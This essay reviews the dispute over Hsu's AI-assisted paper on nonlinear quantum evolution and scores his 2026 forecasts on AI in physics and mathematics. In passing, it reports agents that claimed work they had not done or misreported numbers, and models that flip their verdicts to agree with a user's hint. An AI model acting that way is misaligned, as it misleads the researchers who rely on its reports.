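Hsu's best reply to Oppenheim concerned the Kaplan–Rajendran theory. Its designers believe it escapes the Gisin–Polchinski argument, but it fails the new condition, so Hsu wrote that perhaps the condition is "more powerful than you think". In a later manuscript, Oppenheim accepts that the theory fails the condition but attributes this to nonlocality. He adds that the Gisin–Polchinski argument rules the theory out anyway, because Alice's and Bob's evolution still depends on the state they share.

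Fedida and Kent raise a more basic doubt about whether the theory fails the condition at all. In their own model, as in Kaplan and Rajendran's, the nonlinear term at x depends only on the past light cone of x. They show that the $\delta$ terms are then zero. Events where the past light cones of x and y overlap can influence both points, but the condition concerns whether moving the slice at y changes the term at x. That move cannot change what has already happened in the overlap.

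Fedida and Kent assign quantum states to points in their own way, so their proof doesn't automatically cover Kaplan and Rajendran's theory. But the reasoning seems to apply there too if the averages in the theory are the ones that held at those past events. Hsu's calculation appears to assume that a later move of the slice could alter them. If so, Kajuri's candidate for the most important result in the paper is wrong, GPT-5 answered the referee's question incorrectly, and Gemini and Qwen-Max came to agree with a mistake after several rounds of checking.

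Fedida and Kent are blunter about the general claim. They say other physicists have rebutted the argument that nonlinear theories typically violate the integrability condition, and that what matters is whether the Hamiltonian density is local.

### The Torre–Varadarajan problem

Kajuri's most serious objection is to the Tomonaga–Schwinger method itself. The physicists Torre and Varadarajan studied how the simplest quantum field, one with no interactions, evolves between arbitrary slices. They found that in more than two spacetime dimensions, this evolution generally doesn't correspond to a unitary operator on Fock space, the usual space of states built from particles. Kajuri takes this to mean that the paper's starting equation isn't well defined, and that all its results may be invalid unless a more abstract version of the method works.

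Hsu replied that the problem arises only when many small moves add up to a large one. Each small move remains well defined, and his condition concerns pairs of small moves. His answer is reasonable and fits his earlier description of the condition as necessary but not sufficient. But it narrows the paper's claims, since even a theory that meets the condition may have no consistent evolution between distant slices.

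Kajuri's overall verdict was mixed. He said he would be quite impressed if one of his graduate students had come up with the central idea, and that AI had entered its "graduate student arc", meaning it could produce good work under close supervision.

### Was it hostility to AI?

In the summer of 2026, Hsu (2026) said of the paper, "I think it's actually all correct". He thought many people had simply reacted badly to AI's involvement.

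Hsu reported angry attacks from people who, in his view, couldn't understand the paper, and that is probably true of some of them. In December 2025 the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit called the paper nonsense in a blog post, *Theoretical Physics Slop* (Woit 2025), but he relied on Oppenheim's analysis and offered no calculation of his own. He also suggested in the comments that Hsu, as an AI entrepreneur, had a motive to promote the story. A commenter signing as Sabine thought "nonsense" was somewhat harsh.

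The word "slop" came from Oppenheim, who used it for work that looks technically competent but isn't, and that doesn't advance anyone's understanding. At first he had no reason to doubt the mathematics and objected mainly that the paper was unnecessary. On 7 December, after a closer reading, he added the more serious charge that it tested the wrong property. "Slop" is a harsh word for a paper whose condition other physicists can use, but the more serious charge stands.

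Hostility to AI doesn't explain the technical objections. Oppenheim called AI's progress exciting, and he used Claude Opus 4.5 to polish his manuscript and simulate a round of peer review. Diósi never mentions AI in his comment, and he thanks an AI assistant for helpful discussions in his September paper. Kajuri was impressed by GPT-5's idea but still thought the argument about Weinberg's term didn't work.

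Hsu engaged with his critics. His podcast notes link to a recorded discussion with Kajuri and Oppenheim, and Diósi thanks him for a helpful correspondence. Although that correspondence took place before Hsu called the paper all correct, he didn't address Diósi's argument in his summer remarks. As of early December 2026, neither Hsu nor *Physics Letters B* appears to have published a reply to the argument or a correction. "All correct" is defensible for the derivation of the condition, but hard to defend for the claim about microcausality.

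It is also unclear how much of the error was GPT-5's. Oppenheim attributes the faulty test to the model, which proposed the condition and predicted that nonlinear theories would fail it. But Hsu cited his own 2014 paper to explain why he doubted microcausality. The model may have supplied a sound equation and an overconfident prediction, and Hsu may have found the prediction believable because it matched his earlier work.

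### The models as referees

Oppenheim also asked AI models to review the published paper. He reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all missed the flaw until he pointed them towards it. In his earlier blog post, he wrote that Gemini called the paper a breakthrough, then reversed its assessment as soon as he mentioned the older work. GPT-5.1 did better, reporting without this hint that the paper made no new contribution, but it missed that the condition tested the wrong thing.

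He had seen much the same with a paper in *Nature* in which Aziz and Howl claimed that classical gravity can produce entanglement. He told a model to expect at least two significant mistakes in the paper, but it couldn't find them. When he gave the model the critique he and his colleagues had written, it agreed that the paper was fatally flawed.

Oppenheim's trials were informal. He doesn't give his prompts or say how many times he ran each model, and the models date from late 2025. The human referee at *Physics Letters B* evidently didn't stop the paper either. Even so, the result casts some doubt on generate–verify, because mixing model families doesn't help when they all accept the same framing of the problem. The models Hsu used had agreed on the results, and newer models from two of the same companies then missed the same flaw.

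A verifier that checks the paper line by line will find that most of the algebra works. Oppenheim found the flaw by applying the paper's test for nonlinearity to cases where he already knew the answer, including a linear theory that should have passed. A researcher could ask a model to do that, but Hsu's verifier prompt doesn't include this step.

The models' later agreement with Oppenheim is also weak evidence that he was right. Once prompted, GPT-5.1 told him that his challenge was "exactly the right one", but two months later Diósi argued that the condition was a proper test of covariance after all.

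## Hsu's predictions against the results of 2026

Hsu made his main forecasts on three occasions: in December 2025, soon after he announced his paper, in the *Spectator* two months later, and in the podcast episode he recorded in the summer of 2026. He gave no probabilities and only a few deadlines, so scoring them takes some judgement. This is how they stood in early December 2026:

| Date | Forecast | Result so far |
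|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Working with AI becomes standard in research | Right for many theorists, though nobody has a proper count |
| December 2025 | General AI is further off than people had thought | Probably too cautious, but he gave no date |
| February 2026 | Checking loops become routine | Right for much of mathematics, patchy elsewhere |
| February 2026 | Teams of agents matter more than chat | Right about agents, unclear about teams |
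| February 2026 | Small groups attempt bigger projects | A few examples, but the clearer change is more papers |
| Summer 2026 | No slowdown for about a year | Right so far, due in summer 2027 |
| Summer 2026 | Models become as useful as a very good graduate student or postdoc | Too cautious for calculations, not yet true of whole projects |
| Summer 2026 | Departments may admit fewer PhD students | Too early to tell |
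| Summer 2026 | Significant recursive self-improvement within a year or two | Not due until 2027 or 2028 |

### Calculations in physics

The comparison with a graduate student is the easiest forecast to test, because physicists have now given the models the kind of work graduate students do. Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind started the 50-problem test that *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. They asked experts for hard problems from current research whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and unpublished. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed it until the old answer no longer helped. Supervisors set similar exercises for students starting research, and some researchers turn them into incremental papers.

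One of the 50 problems concerns a type of black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. An earlier paper solves the five-dimensional version. Solving the problem requires finding that paper, reworking its equations for four dimensions, and solving them numerically, with care near points where they become singular. This took one of the earlier paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. Hsu's detour into axiomatic field theory involved a similar mistake, applying a valid result where its assumptions fail.

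GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own code, got this problem right and solved 49 of the 50 overall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 and Gemini 34. Of the two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 and GLM 21. Astra's run cost $116, or about $2.33 a problem. Without web access it still solved 46, which suggests that it has memorised much of the research literature.

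Reports of Astra's score differ because the experts corrected the answer key after the model was first scored. According to Kagan-Kans, Raju presented preliminary results in September in which leading models solved about 60% of the problems, and Astra later solved nearly 90% of the full set. In a post quoted by Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Raju puts that initial score in the "late eighties". According to the post, when the organisers looked into the apparent mistakes, Astra insisted that the experts were wrong. In several cases the experts found subtle errors in their own calculations, and after they corrected them Astra's score rose to 49 out of 50.

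Rechecking only the disagreements can raise a model's score but not lower it. The bias is probably small, since a model is unlikely to arrive at an expert's wrong number by chance, although some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems. Each model also took the test only once, so a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%.

Older benchmarks had made the models look much worse. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous 2026), physicists reviewed the questions, reference answers and grading in six of these benchmarks. Most of the supposed model errors they examined were faults in the tests. With those faults corrected, the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Hsu was talking about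 models of that generation in the summer, and his favourable impression of them was more accurate than the published scores.

For calculations, then, his forecast was too cautious. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. But in their experience, current agents are not good at noticing when a project has stalled and finding a related question that is easier and just as interesting, as a good postdoc would. In *Is Physics Dead?*, Sous (2026) likewise describes agents that drift during a long project, forget what they have already established and struggle to identify the next useful step.

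*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects. Nine agents received published papers, along with unpublished ideas for follow-up work from scientists at US national laboratories. The agents wrote 135 follow-up papers, none of which met all the conditions the scientists had set. Of these papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

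### The autumn of proofs

In February 2026, Hsu wrote that AI had solved a growing number of open problems but had not yet brought a flood of solutions. That was accurate, but the flood came within eight months. By the summer, he reported from conversations with researchers at the laboratories that progress showed no sign of slowing and that people did not expect it to slow in the next year or so.

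djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, has the most striking figure. Of the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. The ranking measures attention and not difficulty, but mathematicians had been paying attention to these problems for a long time without solving them.

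Some of the individual results are extraordinary:

- In September, OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time.
- On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of them.
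- Later in October, OpenAI proved that Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", remains open.
- On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spaced.

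Hsu's forecast of continued progress has held up well for its first few months. His summer judgement that the models were "maybe not quite" at the level of the very best researchers has held up less well, at least for proving theorems that someone else has already stated.

### Are the proofs original?

That judgement rested largely on originality, and Hsu's example was the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős conjectured that, for points on a flat plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

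Hsu called it perhaps the most celebrated result a model had reached on its own, but thought the model had combined ideas from distant fields. Such a proof looks amazing to somebody who knows only one of the fields, but experts from both may decide, after discussing it, that the combination was straightforward. He added that most human research is also like this. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people mostly recombine ideas, including some they have absorbed without remembering where. Hsu was very sympathetic to this view and thinks completely new ideas are far rarer than people suppose.

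If Hsu is right that most good mathematicians also recombine existing ideas, originality is a poor reason to rank the models below them. A lack of completely new ideas would separate the models only from the few people who have such ideas, and only on the rare occasions when they do.

The autumn results mostly support Hsu's description of how the models work, but they also show that recombination can achieve much more than the word suggests. One paper in the October release proves that a large part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis forbids zeros is free of them. Nobody had previously proved this for a strip of any fixed width. Yet Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

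The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in two of OpenAI's solutions. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long times. He writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the two problems could hardly be further apart, and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". So an expert in field B looked at the combination, as Hsu suggested, and was more impressed afterwards.

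Recombination also works outside pure mathematics. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents 100 open-ended problems from active research and up to 12 hours to improve on a working solution. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%, mostly by adapting or combining known methods. These agents did much better than the ones that had to write a convincing follow-up paper, partly because they had a numerical score to improve.

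Counterexamples, which need less insight than a general proof, are a minority of the AI results. They make up 21% of OpenAI's 372 results. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder finds that they make up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

None of this shows that a model has had a completely new idea. Hsu's test is also hard to pass, because with enough hindsight experts can trace almost any proof to earlier work. Outsiders can't easily see how the models found these proofs, since OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the attempts for only ten of them. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson refers to the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, and expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with those ideas if they come to understand them (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*).

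### Where physics has no independent check

Lean can check a proof, and Raju's team could compare each answer with a known number. In theoretical physics, a problem with a checkable answer appears only late in the process. Chandra and colleagues point out that somebody must first construct a theory, ask the right questions of it and turn those questions into a calculation. They think this helps explain why AI agents have not yet led a notable breakthrough in the field. When they asked agents to propose new problems, the agents focused on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. They present this as their experience rather than a measurement.

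Good physics can also fail a check for rigour. In 1983, Robert Laughlin wanted to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which vast numbers of electrons act together in a strong magnetic field. No computer could solve the full equations. As Sous recounts, Laughlin guessed a wave function with the right symmetry and the right behaviour in limiting cases, and won a Nobel Prize for it. A verifier told to examine every step could reasonably have flagged that he hadn't derived it. But experimenters had already measured the effect, so physicists could compare his guess with the measurements.

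The machines needed to observe the effects of quantum gravity, by contrast, are far beyond current technology, according to 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in physics. A model could therefore produce any number of self-consistent theories of quantum gravity that nobody can test. Even the Yang–Mills proof establishes only that a theory makes mathematical sense, not that it describes nature.

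Part of Hsu's forecast is hard to score. If a model proposed a theory of quantum gravity, the first to judge it would be other physicists, who have not yet agreed on what the equation in Hsu's own paper tests. Raju told Kagan-Kans that he won't make a second version of his benchmark. He said people can keep asking the models about open research, but "that's not an evaluation."

### How researchers work and publish

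Hsu expected working with AI to become standard, and it seems to have done so among prominent theorists. Edward Witten credits Claude Opus in recent papers, and Juan Maldacena uses OpenAI's models for calculations and literature searches. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin keeps agents running almost 24 hours a day, though OpenAI gives him his subscription for free. These examples come from Kagan-Kans, who interviewed seven physicists, so they are weak evidence of how common such heavy use is.

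Checking has also become more common. Karch, who supplied one of the wrong answers in Raju's test, now sends Astra one of his old papers each day, and it nearly always finds something to comment on. In mathematics, 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others within days. That is a respectable record for frontier mathematics, but the integrity failures among agent-written papers show that careful checking is not yet universal.

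His forecast about teams of agents was only partly right. In February he expected the most interesting systems to divide the work among a generator, a critic, a formaliser and a searcher. Agents that use tools have overtaken plain chat for serious research. But OpenAI says one agent, working from one prompt, produced almost all of its 372 results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation. The paper on the zeros was an exception, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more computation. Teams may still matter most for the hardest problems. In the summer, Hsu thought it would take another year to find out what large groups of agents can do.

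The third February forecast was that small groups would take on bigger projects because they could explore more approaches and abandon bad ones sooner. One sign of this is that Claude Opus 5.5 took ten hours to reproduce the core of one physicist's doctoral thesis, which had taken a year and 500 pages of calculation by hand. But Chandra and colleagues expect more advanced problems to cost much more than the few dollars they spent per problem, so the advantage may go to well-funded small groups.

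The number of papers has clearly grown. Submissions to the high-energy theory section of arXiv rose by about 30% in a year, according to 虎嗅网. Annual growth had never exceeded 8% in the previous 20 years. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that submissions in some areas doubled in less than 12 months, but adds that the value of the extra work is difficult to measure. Paper counts don't measure how ambitious each project is. Since agents now do "turn-the-crank" calculations for a few dollars, at least some of the growth is probably incremental work.

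Even less data supports the forecast about PhD places. Raju has stopped taking new PhD students for the time being, but one professor's pause isn't a trend. Chandra and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even if admissions stayed the same. Until recently, some of their 50 problems would have made good first projects, in which a student learned the methods and obtained an original result. An agent can now produce that result in an afternoon, so a supervisor can assign these problems only as exercises.

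### From physics to self-improvement

Hsu also follows the models' progress in physics because he thinks it indicates how soon they will be able to improve themselves. In recursive self-improvement, AI models design and test better versions of themselves, which then do the same. He thinks the main obstacles are training data and architecture (the way information flows through the network) rather than writing code, since the central training program for a large model may be only a few hundred lines long. He suspects the best possible architecture could be ten or a hundred times more efficient than current ones. Looking for it involves the mathematics of information flow and training dynamics, which resembles what physicists do.

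His example comes from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. In a standard network, each layer passes its output to the next. Researchers at ByteDance had added side channels, called hyperconnections, that let information skip layers, but these made training unstable. DeepSeek restored stability by constraining the matrices that control the channels, and the resulting model performed better. Hsu can imagine a model proposing such a change, trying it on a small network of about eight billion parameters, and adopting it in the next full-sized version if it worked.

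This plan doesn't require original ideas, because most of the ideas are already in the literature and nobody has tried all the combinations. With 10 options for one part of a network, 20 for another and 30 for a third, there would be 6,000 designs to consider. Each small training run also gives a measurable result, so a model working on architecture would have the kind of feedback that quantum gravity research lacks.

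The connection is plausible, but skill at calculation carries over only to some of the work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents make progress on AI research tasks when success is easy to verify, but that real research also requires choosing hypotheses, backtracking and trying unconventional approaches. Early evidence from David Owen of Epoch AI also suggests that AI can't yet automate AI research (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026).

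Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but fully autonomous in none of it, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's published figures.

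The rise is steep, but the measure has weaknesses. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude itself researched and rated how automated they were. Many tasks may also have been just below the threshold in February, so a modest improvement in the model could have pushed them over it together. Hsu would look for a different sign of recursive self-improvement, which is that the models' rate of progress starts to rise as people contribute less.

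Hsu expected that to take a year or two from the summer of 2026, so the forecast can't be proved wrong before the summer of 2028. His earlier remark that general AI was further off than people had thought now looks too cautious, though he never defined general AI or named a year. He had largely moved away from that view by the summer, when he said that effective self-improvement was close to the threshold.
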